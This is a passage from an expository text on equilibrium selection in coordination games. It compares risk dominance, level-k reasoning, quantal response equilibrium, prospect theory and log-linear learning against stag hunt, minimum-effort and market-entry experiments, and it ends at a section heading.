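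The models disagree more sharply when the hunters have different payoffs. Suppose Ann's hare is worth 1, as before, but Ben's is worth 2.6. Ann should choose Stag if she thinks the probability that Ben will choose it is above 1/3, but Ben should choose Stag only if he thinks the probability that Ann will is above 0.6. In an asymmetric game, we find the risk-dominant equilibrium by multiplying what each player would lose by deviating alone and choosing the equilibrium with the larger product. At the Stag equilibrium, Ann would lose 4 and Ben 2.4, for a product of 9.6. At the Hare equilibrium, they would lose 2 and 3.6, for a product of 7.2, so Stag is risk dominant.

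In the level-k model, Ann chooses Stag at level 1 and Ben chooses Hare. At level 2, each responds to the other's level-1 choice, so Ann switches to Hare and Ben to Stag. They switch again at each higher level, so two players at the same level never coordinate. A cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 predicts that 64% of players in Ann's position choose Stag and 43% of those in Ben's. QRE at λ = 1 predicts 97% and 90%.

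If we multiply all of Ben's payoffs by 10, the two products become 96 and 72, so Stag is still risk dominant, and the level-k and cognitive hierarchy predictions don't change. But the principal branch now leads to Hare. At λ = 1, Ann chooses Stag 12% of the time and Ben almost never does. When λ is small, Ann's choices are still nearly random, while the larger payoffs already make Ben choose precisely. Ben's best response to a nearly random partner is Hare, and as λ grows, Ann increasingly chooses Hare in response.

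This example qualifies the risk-dominance result in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, show that the result need not hold. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, give conditions that guarantee it. If the players have different best responses to a random partner, it is enough that the player who prefers the risk-dominant action gains more from it than the other player gains from the alternative. Before the change, Ann gained 1 from Stag against a random partner and Ben gained 0.6 from Hare, so the condition held. Afterwards Ben gained 6, so it no longer did. Their result covers logit and any other noise that depends only on payoff differences and treats all players and actions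 alike.

The type of noise can affect which equilibrium is selected too. Zhang and Hofbauer also consider players who maximize λ times their expected payoff plus the sum of the logarithms of their action probabilities. The selected equilibrium is the one with the larger sum of square roots of the players' losses from deviating. In the original game between Ann and Ben, the sums are 3.55 for Stag and 3.31 for Hare. When Ben's payoffs are multiplied by 10, they become 6.90 and 7.41, so this rule switches to Hare as well. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) extends the rule to two-player games with any number of actions, provided that players earn nothing when their actions differ. It also gives a three-player example where the rule fails.

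### Do risk biases help hunters coordinate?

In *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, Ferreira, Santos and Pequito (2021) combine CPT with level-k reasoning and conclude that both help people coordinate. They suggest that people may coordinate well because of their cognitive biases. Their first test uses the same stag hunt, with payoffs of 5, −1 and 1.

For probability weights, they use a function proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec:

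w(p) = exp(−α · (−log p)^δ)

Players overweight most probabilities when α is low and underweight most of them when α is high. Ferreira and colleagues also vary the reference point, loss aversion and the curvature of the value function, changing two parameters at a time. By default, the reference point is 0, α is 1, and there is no loss aversion or curvature. For each combination, they find the mixed equilibrium and treat a probability of Stag above 1/3 as better coordination.

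By this measure, coordination improves when hunters see the game in terms of gains and underweight high probabilities, or see it in terms of losses and overweight low probabilities. More loss aversion can also improve coordination when the reference point is near zero. Ferreira and colleagues explain that loss aversion makes the hare seem worse than it is, but with a reference point of zero, the hare is a certain gain, which loss aversion does not affect. Loss aversion instead makes hunting the stag alone seem worse.

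However, the mixed-equilibrium probability is also the belief threshold, since a hunter is indifferent when the partner chooses Stag with exactly this probability. If it rises from 0.33 to 0.58, hunters need more trust in each other before they will choose Stag. The biases that Ferreira and colleagues credit with better coordination make hunters more pessimistic about hunting stag, either by making a large gain seem less likely or by making a large loss seem more likely.

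If hunters played the mixed equilibrium, they would earn more when its probability of Stag was higher. At 0.33, both choose Stag 11% of the time and each earns 1 on average. At 0.58, both choose it 34% of the time and each earns 1.86. But the equilibrium is unstable, because a small departure from it gives everyone a reason to move further away. A hunter with a threshold of 0.58 strictly prefers Stag if 60% of possible partners choose it, but strictly prefers Hare if only 56% do.

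The mixed-equilibrium probability makes more sense as a frequency in games where departures from the equilibrium tend to be corrected. In the fight-or-share contest, for example, fighting becomes less attractive as more opponents fight, so play can settle near the mixed equilibrium. In a stag hunt, the probability is instead the threshold between beliefs that lead to Stag and those that lead to Hare.

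The mixed-equilibrium probability of Stag is a poor prediction of how often hunters will choose it. Raising the hare's value from 1 to 3 raises that probability from 33% to 67%, but making hares more valuable is very unlikely to lead more people to hunt stags. The probability makes more sense as a threshold for how confident a hunter must be that the other will choose Stag, since a better safe option means that a hunter needs more confidence to take the risk. If the hunters' initial beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 67% of them would choose Stag in the original game and 33% would in the version with the better hare. With the 1992 parameters for cumulative prospect theory, only 42% would choose Stag in the original game.

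The threshold also determines risk dominance. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) notes that in a symmetric coordination game, an action with a mixed-equilibrium probability above 1/2 is not risk-dominant. When biases raise Stag's mixed-equilibrium probability from 0.33 to 0.58, Hare becomes the better choice against a random partner, so the level-1 CPT hunter chooses Hare.

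Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, use the threshold to study how attitudes to risk affect repeated play. They value a gamble R at (1/r) · log E[exp(rR)], where E is the average over outcomes. A negative r means risk aversion, a positive r means risk seeking, and r = 0 gives the ordinary average. In the running stag hunt, the threshold is 0.67 at r = −0.5, 0.33 at r = 0 and 0.09 at r = 0.5. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the threshold falls steadily from 1 to 0 as r increases in games like this one. They find that risk seeking favors the equilibrium with the higher payoff and risk aversion favors the safe one, which is the opposite of what the frequency reading implies.

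### A stag hunt with movement

In the second test, Ferreira and colleagues use a Markov game, in which the players' actions and chance determine each new state. Two hunters walk along a canyon with 16 positions. At each step, a hunter tries to go left, stay or go right, but may fail and end up somewhere else. A hunter can catch hares alone at one position, but it takes both hunters to catch stags at another. Rewards continue indefinitely, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. Level-0 hunters move at random.

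With a reference point of zero, CPT hunters come to spend most of their time together at the stags as their level of reasoning rises. One hunter at level 2 and the other at level 1 is enough, and levels above 3 make no difference in the long run. Expected-utility hunters fail to coordinate under the same conditions, though replacing just one of them with a CPT hunter helps. Greater patience helps both kinds of hunter.

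This result does not rely on the mixed equilibrium, so the objection to the first test does not apply. But the hunters here have very different biases from those in the 1992 estimates. They have no loss aversion and a linear value function, with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 in the weighting function. They give a 5% chance a weight of 26% and a 50% chance a weight of 70%, compared with 13% and 42% for gains in the 1992 version. They overweight every probability below 99.9%, which makes them optimistic about gains.

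In the one-shot game, the same weights lower the belief threshold from 0.33 to 0.13. Hunters with these weights did better than expected-utility hunters, which fits the reading that a lower threshold makes coordination easier. Ferreira and colleagues also found that low reference points led hunters to the stags and high ones led them to the hares. This is consistent with the one-shot threshold, which, with the same weights, rises from 0.09 at a reference point of −1 to 0.13 at 0, 0.18 at 1 and 0.25 at 2. A one-shot calculation cannot predict exactly where hunters will end up in the canyon, since distance and patience also matter, but it gives the correct direction for the effects of both the weights and the reference point.

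The level of reasoning also matters here, unlike in the one-shot game, where every level above 0 makes the same choice. At a reference point of 1, hunters at low levels prefer the hares, while hunters at higher levels mostly hunt stags. In the canyon, a hunter's best move depends on where both hunters are. A hunter who is already near the stags may stay there even at level 1. A level-2 hunter expects this and is willing to approach from further away, so hunters head for the stags from more positions at each higher level.

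The benefit of CPT, however, depends heavily on its parameters. Ferreira and colleagues report that lowering the value function's exponent from 1 to 0.99 or 0.95 makes coordination difficult, even at higher levels of reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponent at 0.88 and also found strong loss aversion, which these hunters lack. The canyon game therefore supports the claim that optimism about uncertain gains helps hunters coordinate, but not the broader claim that typical human biases do.

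## What do people do in coordination experiments?

In a symmetric stag hunt, level-k, cognitive hierarchy and the principal branch of quantal response equilibrium (QRE) all predict the risk-dominant action. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) is the broadest check of that prediction. It pools eight earlier stag hunt experiments, with 970 subjects, and adds a new one. It describes each game by the size of Stag's basin of attraction, the highest probability of the partner choosing Hare at which Stag is still a best response. This size is one minus the belief threshold, so Stag is risk dominant when its basin is larger than one half.

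### How often do people choose Stag?

In the earlier experiments, people played a single stag hunt repeatedly with changing partners. Stag was risk dominant in only two of the 18 treatments. In both, about 90% of people chose stag in the first round, and at least 96% did by the eighth.

The results are much less consistent when Hare is risk dominant. By the eighth round, the share choosing Stag ranged from 0% in some games to 90% in another. In a game with a belief threshold of 0.75, everyone chose Stag in at least one session and nobody did in another, even though the payoffs were identical.

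First-round choices are a bigger problem for the models. The pooled data include eleven payoff combinations where Hare is risk dominant, and in eight of them most people started with Stag. The cognitive hierarchy model with an average of 1.5 steps predicts 11% Stag in all eleven, and principal-branch QRE always predicts less than half. Level-k could explain these choices if level-0 players are assumed to be drawn to the highest payoff, since a level-1 player who expects this may choose Stag too. But then the model no longer predicts that players choose the risk-dominant action.

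The new experiment covered a wider range of games. Seventy students at Brown University played 15 rounds, each with a new partner. In every round they saw 16 stag hunts on one screen and chose an action in each. If both players chose Stag, they got 90 points each, and if both chose Hare, they got 60 each. The payoffs for failing to coordinate varied from game to game. The table shows nine of the games and the QRE prediction at a low precision of 0.02 per point.

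| Belief threshold | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 15 | QRE, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 84% | 97% | 68% |
| 0.38 | 73% | 91% | 63% |
| 0.43 | 63% | 57% | 59% |
| 0.44 | 73% | 84% | 52% |
| 0.47 | 59% | 40% | 52% |
| 0.53 | 43% | 19% | 48% |
| 0.67 | 44% | 10% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 50% | 46% |
| 0.91 | 40% | 9% | 35% |

Across all 16 games, people chose Stag 74% of the time in the first round when it was risk dominant and 47% when it was not. By the last round, the shares were 80% and 22%. Risk dominance therefore affects choices, and its effect grows with experience, but the first-round gap is far smaller than the cognitive hierarchy predicts (89% and 11%). The share choosing Stag also changes gradually with the threshold instead of jumping at one half.

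QRE explains the gradual change. It also helps explain the unusual game in the table, where half the players still chose Stag in round 15 despite a threshold of 0.80. A lone stag hunter in that game still got 40 points, so choosing Stag by mistake lost fairly few points. QRE therefore predicts more Stag there than at a threshold of 0.67. But it underestimates the first-round share in eight of the nine games, because people choose Stag more often than noise around risk dominance can explain.

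No model based only on payoffs can explain why groups facing the same game diverge. At a threshold of 0.43, the share of Stag choices rose above 90% in one session of the new experiment and fell below 20% in another.

### Does the cost of a mistake matter?

Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck designed three stag hunts in 2001 to separate noisy from exact best response. In all three, Stag pays 45 if the partner also chooses it and nothing otherwise, and it has the higher expected payoff when the probability p that the partner chooses Stag is above 0.80. The games differ only in the payoffs from Hare. Stag's expected payoff minus Hare's is 15p − 12 in the first game, 25p − 20 in the second and 50p − 40 in the third.

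All three games have the same threshold, so exact best responders should behave the same way in each, while noisy players should choose Hare more reliably when mistakes reduce their payoffs more. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds. The frequencies below come from Dal Bó and colleagues, who combine data from the first game with data from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

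| Hare pays (partner chooses Stag / Hare) | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 8 | QRE, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 / 12 | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| 40 / 20 | 70% | 55% | 37% |
| 35 / 40 | 53% | 31% | 17% |

The differences go in the direction that noisy best response predicts, and they grow with experience. Prospect theory without noise does not explain them, because cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with the 1992 parameters raises the threshold to 0.96 or 0.97 in all three games.

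However, the games differ in more than the cost of mistakes. Hare pays 12 or 42 in the first game but 35 or 40 in the third, so it also becomes a much safer choice. In 2012, Dimitri Dubois and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The frequency of Stag did not change when they raised the cost of mistakes while keeping the spread of Hare's payoffs in proportion to Stag's, but it changed sharply when they changed only the relative spread. They did confirm that costlier mistakes made people respond more closely to what had happened in earlier rounds, which is the effect precision should have. The original result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that noise explains how often people choose Stag.

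### The minimum-effort game

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, had pairs of students choose effort levels between 110 and 170. Each student received the lower of the two efforts, in cents, minus a cost for each unit of their own effort. That cost was 0.25 cents in three sessions and 0.75 cents in three others. Each session had ten students, who played ten rounds with randomly chosen partners.

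Any effort level is a Nash equilibrium if both players choose it. A player who goes one unit above the partner's effort loses c and gains nothing, while a player who goes one unit below saves c but loses 1. This is true at either cost, so the set of pure equilibria is the same, and the best response to a known effort is always to match it.

Average effort started near the middle of the range in both treatments, then rose in the low-cost treatment and fell in the high-cost one. Over the last three rounds, it averaged 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost.

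Logit QRE predicts this because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. If F(e) is the probability that the partner's effort is below e, then raising effort slightly at e changes the expected payoff at the rate

1 − F(e) − c

The first part, 1 − F(e), is the chance that the partner is working harder, in which case the extra effort raises the minimum. When c is low, choosing too much effort loses less money than choosing too little. Noisy players therefore err upward, which makes higher effort pay better for their partners too. At the estimated precision of about 0.135 for each cent of payoff, the equilibrium averages are 154 and 126.

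A level-1 player gets to nearly the same place without any equilibrium. If the partner picks at random between 110 and 170, the chance that the partner's effort is above e is (170 − e)/60. The level-1 player raises effort until this chance equals c, which gives

e = 170 − 60c

A level-1 player chooses 155 at the low cost and 125 at the high cost, and players at all higher levels do the same. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, the level-0 players pull the averages slightly toward the middle, to about 152 and 128.

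The averages from the two-person game therefore cannot separate noise from limited reasoning, but first-round choices are better suited to this. If level-k describes first-time play, most first-round efforts should have been at 155 or 125. Instead, Goeree and Holt could not reject the hypothesis that first-round efforts were spread evenly across the range, or that they were the same at both costs. Each treatment had only 30 choices, but a spike containing three-quarters of them would have been obvious. The level-1 predictions fit the last few rounds, although level-k is usually justified as a model of first-time play.

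Goeree and Holt also ran three-player games and predicted the choices in them using the precision estimated from the two-person game. In some sessions, the group's output depended on the middle effort instead of the lowest. The level-1 predictions follow from the same reasoning, with two partners who choose at random.

| Game | Cost | Level 1 | Logit QRE | Last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
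| Minimum, two players | 0.25 | 155 | 154 | 159 |
| Minimum, two players | 0.75 | 125 | 126 | 126 |
| Minimum, three players | 0.10 | 151 | 154 | Near 170 |
| Minimum, three players | 0.50 | 128 | 129 | Close to QRE |
| Median, three players | 0.10 | 167 | 150 | 157 |
| Median, three players | 0.40 | 110 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Median, three players | 0.60 | 110 | 130 | 113 |

The predictions differ most in the median game, where a player's extra effort raises the median only if one partner is working harder than the player and the other less hard. A level-1 player should choose an effort well above the middle of the range if the cost of effort is below 3/8, and the minimum if it is above. At a cost of 0.40, the minimum is better by only about one cent. In those two sessions, about two-thirds of the final efforts were within 10 of either end of the range.

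In *Step thinking and costly coordination*, Fatas and Morales (2013) argue that this jump explains the two clusters, and that step-by-step reasoning fits the long-run results surprisingly well at every cost. Logit QRE also produces two clusters at this cost, and its predicted average is much closer to the observed one. A level-1 player needs some noise to reach the upper cluster, so a model with both step-by-step reasoning and noise seems to suit the median game better.

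Neither model explains the differences between sessions. The three high-cost sessions of the two-person game ended at 131, 112 and 135. In the session that ended at 112, efforts were low from the start, and students presumably learned to expect little effort from each other. Higher effort costs may also have a benefit. Myung and Romero (2013) find that groups settle faster when effort costs more, and that this gain in efficiency outweighs the forces that lower earnings.

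### Larger groups and first impressions

In the best-known minimum-effort experiments, run by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in 1990, 14 to 16 players chose efforts from 1 to 7. When effort was free, 96% chose the highest level by the last round. When effort had a cost of one half, more than three-quarters chose the lowest.

A level-1 player's first choice in this game depends on how they imagine the others will choose. If they imagine 14 others choosing independently and at random, the chance that all of them choose at least 2 is about 12%, so an effort of 1 is best. If they instead imagine that the others will all choose the same unknown number, the chance that this number is at least 4 is 4/7, and an effort of 4 is best.

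Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2009), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, fitted several models to first-round choices in coordination games. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models usually fit better than logit QRE, but a simple model in which people aim for the payoff-dominant equilibrium and make errors usually fit better still. This agrees with pooled data from stag hunt experiments, in which most people chose Stag in the first round even when it was not risk dominant.

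Individual behavior is harder to reconcile with fixed levels. In Cooper, Fatas and colleagues' *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, two players in a minimum-effort game chose efforts from 110 to 200, and each had an effort cost of 0.20 or 0.80, which could differ from the partner's. A level-1 player with a low cost chooses 180 or 190, whatever the partner's cost is. A level-2 player responds only to the partner's cost, and chooses 120 or 130 if it is high. By changing one cost at a time, the experimenters could see which cost a person responded to.

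Only about 20% of subjects clearly behaved consistently with the same level throughout a given type of game, and almost nobody did so across minimum-effort games and two types of pricing and claims games. The level-k model still predicted the overall distribution of choices well in types of game that Cooper and colleagues had left out when fitting it. The share of people at each level seems more stable than any one person's level.

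### Do people avoid losses or risk?

To test whether attitudes to risk keep people from choosing Stag, Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 students in lottery tickets. Each point gave a 1% chance of winning $35, so players who maximize expected utility should maximize their average points, however cautious they are about money.

The same is true of a CPT player who combines all the probabilities into one overall chance of winning, because there is only one prize and a higher chance of winning it always gets a higher weight. When the points are paid in money, however, CPT can change the threshold considerably. In one game, it rises from 0.44 to 0.57 if players count every payoff as a gain. CPT therefore predicts more Stag choices with lottery tickets than with money. But by the last round, choices did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of the 16 games.

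Neumann, Bengart and Vogt (2023), in *Which Expectations to Follow*, had 151 people play a stag hunt once, state what they expected of their partner, and choose between lotteries with the same payoffs as the game. People's stated expectations explained their choices in the game, and what they believed their partner expected of them explained those choices even better. Attitudes to risk had no direct effect on choices, although they were slightly related to the beliefs. However, some earlier studies cited in the paper found that risk-averse people avoid the uncertain action.

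None of these games involved losses. Prospect theory makes its most distinctive prediction about games with losses, where adding a constant to every payoff can change behavior. The CPT hunter's threshold in the original stag hunt is 0.58. Adding 1 to every payoff removes the possible loss from hunting stag alone, and the threshold falls to 0.42. Subtracting 2 instead makes hunting hare a certain loss, and the threshold falls to 0.37.

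Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer found evidence in 1996 of what they called loss avoidance, using a median-effort game with an entry fee. When everyone had to pay the fee, players coordinated on higher efforts, since the lower equilibria would have lost them money. Cachon and Camerer treated loss avoidance as a principle for selecting equilibria. It works partly through beliefs, because a player who expects others to avoid sure losses has a reason to choose high effort too.

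Ondřej Rydval and Andreas Ortmann tested the idea in simple stag hunts in 2005. In 2012, Nick Feltovich, Atsushi Iwasaki and Sobei Oda compared three stag hunts whose payoffs differed only by a constant. They tested whether people avoid an action that is certain to lose money, and whether they avoid one that might lose money when the other action guarantees a gain. Differences in behaviour between the games were hard to detect in the first round but grew over time, and the significant ones were in the predicted direction.

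Loss aversion hardly shows in the first round, which is surprising if it is a stable preference. A small difference in how people value the outcomes could still have a large effect later, because once a few more people choose Hare, others see this and have a reason to choose it too. The effect of adding a constant to the payoffs is the clearest evidence for prospect theory in coordination games, since none of the other models can explain it.

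### How do people coordinate on who enters a market?

In some coordination games, players need to choose different actions. In one such game, a large group of people decide separately whether to enter a market, and entering pays more than staying out only if the share who enter is below the market's capacity. In equilibrium, the share who enter equals capacity. Participants in experiments come close to this equilibrium without communicating, and Kahneman wrote in 1988 that to a psychologist it looked like magic.

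Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model offers an explanation. In an example with a capacity of 30% and τ = 1.5, level-0 players enter half the time, so level-1 players expect too many entrants and stay out. Level-2 players think that 40% of the others are at level 0, so they expect only 20% to enter, and they enter. Level-3 players take these entrants into account, expect about 45% entry and stay out, as do players at every higher level. In total, 36% of players enter.

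| Capacity | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted entry | 11% | 36% | 41% | 59% | 64% | 89% |

Players in this model don't coordinate on purpose, but those who think further fill the gaps left by those who think less. Crawford and colleagues therefore treat these games as an example of symmetry breaking. The model also predicts slightly too much entry when capacity is low and too little when it is high, a pattern that Camerer and colleagues report in their experiments.

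But QRE also predicts too much entry at low capacities and too little at high ones. If capacity is below one half and the share of entrants were at or below it, entering would be at least as good as staying out. Noisy players would then enter at least half the time, which is more than capacity. Entry must therefore be above capacity, but below one half because entering is then the worse action. The same argument in reverse gives too little entry at high capacities. Near-equilibrium entry is therefore only weak evidence for cognitive hierarchy over QRE.

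### Does it matter which other games people have seen?

The models covered so far predict behavior from the payoffs of one game at a time. In the new stag hunt experiment, behavior also depended on which other games people saw. Dal Bó and colleagues had two separate groups each play only a different one of the 16 games, and both groups chose Stag far more often than the people who saw all 16. In the game with a threshold of 0.62, the share choosing Stag rose to a high level with experience when it was the only game people played, but fell to 20% when it was one of 16.

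Greater complexity is one possible reason. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues added three intermediate actions to each of the single games, but the balance between Stag and Hare hardly changed. Neighboring games on the screen did affect first-round choices. People chose Stag more often in a game if Stag was also a safer choice in the games next to it.

Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, propose a more general reason why context matters. In their theory, people perceive a game's payoffs imprecisely but use their limited attention efficiently, so they distinguish payoffs more finely when the games they face cover a smaller range. Suppose two players each choose Stag whenever the threshold seems to be below one half. The standard deviation of each player's error is a tenth of the range of thresholds. If thresholds run from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.45 will seem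 to be above one half 31% of the time, and the two players will choose the same action 57% of the time. If thresholds run from 0.4 to 0.6, the error is a fifth as large, and at the same threshold of 0.45 they will choose the same action 99% of the time.

In Frydman and Nunnari's experiment, people coordinated more often when the payoffs came from a narrower distribution, which supports the prediction. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behavior to cognitive noise. An earlier version, *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (2021), connects the theory to global games. Here the uncertainty about payoffs comes from the players' own perception, even if the payoffs are printed in front of them.

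This differs from ordinary QRE, where a player's precision doesn't depend on earlier games. If this account is right, a researcher who estimates λ from one set of games and applies it to games with a wider range of payoffs would predict too few mistakes.

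## Where does repeated play with noisy best responses settle?

When people play the same game many times, they can respond to what others have just done instead of predicting it from the payoffs. Log-linear learning models noisy players who do this. They start with any combination of actions. At each step, one randomly chosen player sees the others' current actions and chooses again by the logit rule with precision β, while everyone else keeps their action.

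In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, −1 and 1, Stag's payoff is 4 higher than Hare's if the partner is hunting stag, so a hunter with β = 1 chooses Stag 98% of the time. If the partner is hunting hare, Stag's payoff is 2 lower, and the hunter chooses it 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule differs from quantal response equilibrium (QRE), where players respond to one another's mixed strategies rather than their latest actions.

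The hunters never stay at one combination of actions for good, because every action always has some chance of being chosen. Over time, the share of time they spend at each combination approaches a fixed value, which a short formula gives in many games.

### The potential function

A potential function assigns one number to each combination of actions. When only one player changes action, this number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In the stag hunt, we can set the potential to 0 when both hunt hares. If one hunter switches to Stag, their payoff drops from 1 to −1, so the potential of a mismatch is −2. If the other hunter then switches too, their payoff rises from 1 to 5, so the potential when both hunt stag is 2.

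In a game with a potential function Φ, the long-run probability of a combination a is

π(a) = exp(βΦ(a)) / Σ exp(βΦ(b))

where the sum covers every combination b. Physicists call this the Gibbs distribution. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) notes that the learning process itself is also familiar from physics, as Glauber dynamics with a temperature of 1/β.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose both hunters are hunting hares. The chance that the next step moves the first hunter to Stag is ½ · 1/(1 + e^(2β)), where ½ is the chance of picking that hunter. Once the first hunter is at Stag, the chance of the reverse move is ½ · e^(2β)/(1 + e^(2β)). The reverse move is e^(2β) times as likely, so moves in the two directions are equally frequent if the pair spends e^(2β) times as long with both at Hare as with only the first hunter at Stag.

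When one player changes action, the probability of that move divided by the probability of its reverse is exp(β × the change in the player's payoff). In a potential game, this payoff change equals the change in the potential Φ. So if the process spends time in each combination of actions in proportion to exp(βΦ), every move happens as often as its reverse, and the distribution stays the same. It is the only stationary distribution, because at finite β the process can reach any combination from any other.

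| Combination | Potential | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Hare | 0 | 26% | 12% | 2% |
| One of each | −2 | 28% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| Both Stag | 2 | 46% | 85% | 98% |

At β = 1, each hunter chooses Stag 87% of the time, compared with 98% in QRE. The pair sometimes switches to hunting hares and keeps doing so for a while, which cannot happen in QRE because the players' choices are independent. At β = 0.3, each hunter chooses Stag slightly less often than in QRE (60% against 63%), but both choose it together more often (46% against 40%).

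The order of moves matters too. If both hunters revised at every step, each would still choose Stag 87% of the time at β = 1, but they would mismatch 23% of the time instead of 3%. After a mismatch, each tends to copy what the other just did, so they often swap choices and mismatch again.

Not every game has a potential function. In matching pennies with a prize of 80 cents, one player can always gain 40 cents by switching. Four such switches bring the players back to where they started, so a potential function would have to rise by $1.60 and also return to its starting value, which is impossible.

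### What happens when mistakes become rare?

As β increases, the Gibbs distribution concentrates on the combinations with the highest potential. *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (2019) defines stochastically stable combinations as those that keep a positive probability in the limit. In the original stag hunt, the only stochastically stable combination is the one where both players hunt stag. If a hare is worth 3, the potential of that combination becomes −2, and the only stochastically stable combination is the one where both hunt hares. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the potential is highest at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if the other equilibrium has higher payoffs.

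Lawrence Blume published this analysis of logit players in 1993. Two other papers that year, one by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and the other by Peyton Young, assume a different kind of mistake. In both, players best respond to recent play, except that with a small probability ε they choose something else, regardless of how much payoff they lose.

For example, 11 hunters each play the stag hunt with all the others, and everyone revises at once. A hunter prefers Stag if at least four of the other ten chose it last time. Four simultaneous mistakes are enough to start a move from everyone hunting hares to everyone hunting stags, but starting the reverse move takes eight. Their probabilities are roughly proportional to ε⁴ and ε⁸, so as ε shrinks, the group spends almost all its time hunting stags. In symmetric two-action games, both kinds of mistake therefore lead to the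 risk-dominant equilibrium.

### Does the kind of mistake matter?

Where play settles can depend on how likely mistakes are in each state. Suppose the 11 hunters err with probability ε when they are all hunting stags but only ε³ when they are all hunting hares. The move to Stag now has a chance of about ε¹², which is smaller than the ε⁸ chance of the move to Hare, so the group spends most of its time hunting hares. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that a suitable choice of mistake probabilities can select any equilibrium. They concluded that theories of this type have to justify their assumptions about mistakes.

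Less contrived mistakes can also give different answers. *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) uses a game in which 20 players choose between actions a and b. In one version, a majority of 15 prefers to coordinate on a and a minority of five prefers b. A match on a gives a majority player 58 points and a minority player 20, while a match on b gives them 42 and 80. A mismatch gives no points, and each player's payoff is the average from matching with each of the other 19. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose a, for everyone to choose b, or for each group to choose its preferred action.

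If players revise one at a time, getting from all-b to all-a takes nine mistakes. Once eight majority players have switched to a by mistake, the rest of the majority want to switch too. One mistake by a minority player then leads the rest of the minority to switch. Getting back takes 11 mistakes, four by minority players and seven by majority players. When all mistakes are equally likely, only their number matters, so the population spends most of its time at all-a.

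Under the logit rule, the payoff lost through the mistakes matters instead. The players who make the nine mistakes lose about 190 points in total, while those who make the 11 mistakes lose only about 160. The population therefore spends most of its time at all-b. Lim and Neary report the same two predictions for this game. They also consider directed mistakes, which players make only toward their own group's favorite action, and these select all-b as well.

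*Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* similarly finds that the norm two groups develop for dividing gains depends on the kind of mistakes people make. When people make logit mistakes directed toward their own advantage, the long-run norm is the egalitarian bargaining solution. Undirected logit mistakes lead to a different norm, and mistakes that don't depend on payoffs lead to still other norms.

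### How long does it take?

A long-run distribution is of little use as a prediction if people stop playing before they reach it. Two hunters who both start by hunting hares take 18 steps on average until both hunt stag if β = 1, about 810 if β = 3, and about 44,000 if β = 5. With β = 5, they eventually spend more than 99.99% of their time hunting stags. More precise hunters choose the better equilibrium more reliably in the long run, but they take much longer to leave a bad one because leaving requires a mistake. Physicists call a state metastable if a system stays in it for a long time before moving to a more stable one.

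Larger groups make this worse when everyone plays everyone. If each of the 11 hunters errs 1% of the time, four of them will err together about once in 320,000 rounds. On a circle where each hunter plays only with two neighbors, one mistake can be enough, because a hunter with one stag-hunting neighbor out of two is above the belief threshold of 1/3. If a neighbor revises before the mistaken hunter does, the two can keep each other hunting stag, and the change spreads around the circle. Glenn Ellison noted in 1993 how much these times can vary, and Lim and Neary cite later work showing that play typically converges much faster on networks than when people meet at random.

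Most laboratory experiments are too short to test long-run predictions. A long-lasting effect of the starting point could explain why groups diverged in Dal Bó and colleagues' 15-round stag hunts, but we can't tell from those results where the groups would have ended up.

### Players who remember everything

In log-linear learning, players respond only to the current actions. In stochastic fictitious play, each player tracks how often opponents have chosen each action, treats these frequencies as probabilities and responds noisily to them.

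Suppose a hunter has a precision of 2 and a partner who has chosen Stag in 10 of 100 rounds. The hunter chooses Stag 5.7% of the time. If the partner chooses Stag in the next round, the partner's frequency of Stag rises only to 10.9%, and the hunter's chance of choosing Stag rises to 6.3%. A log-linear learner with the same precision would respond to the partner's switch by choosing Stag more than 99.9% of the time.

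Average beliefs stop moving when they match the opponents' choice probabilities, which is the condition for QRE. At a precision of 1, the stag hunt has only one QRE, so the hunters end up there whatever they believed at first. At a precision of 2, the middle QRE is at 24% Stag, and hunters whose beliefs start well below it will probably settle near the lowest QRE, at 2%. The longer they play, the less any single surprise changes their beliefs. Log-linear learners with β = 2 would both hunt stag 98% of the time, wherever they started. A model of learning therefore has to specify how much players remember as well as how precisely they choose.

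Fictitious play may also fail to settle. In some games similar to rock-paper-scissors, the mixed equilibrium is unstable, and play circles around it along a path called the Shapley polygon. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) designed an experiment around the time average of this path (TASP), which gives a precise prediction even though play never converges. They compared two versions of rock-paper-scissors, both with a fourth action called Dumb. Each version has a single Nash equilibrium, which is stable under learning in one and unstable in the other.

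### Stag hunts on networks

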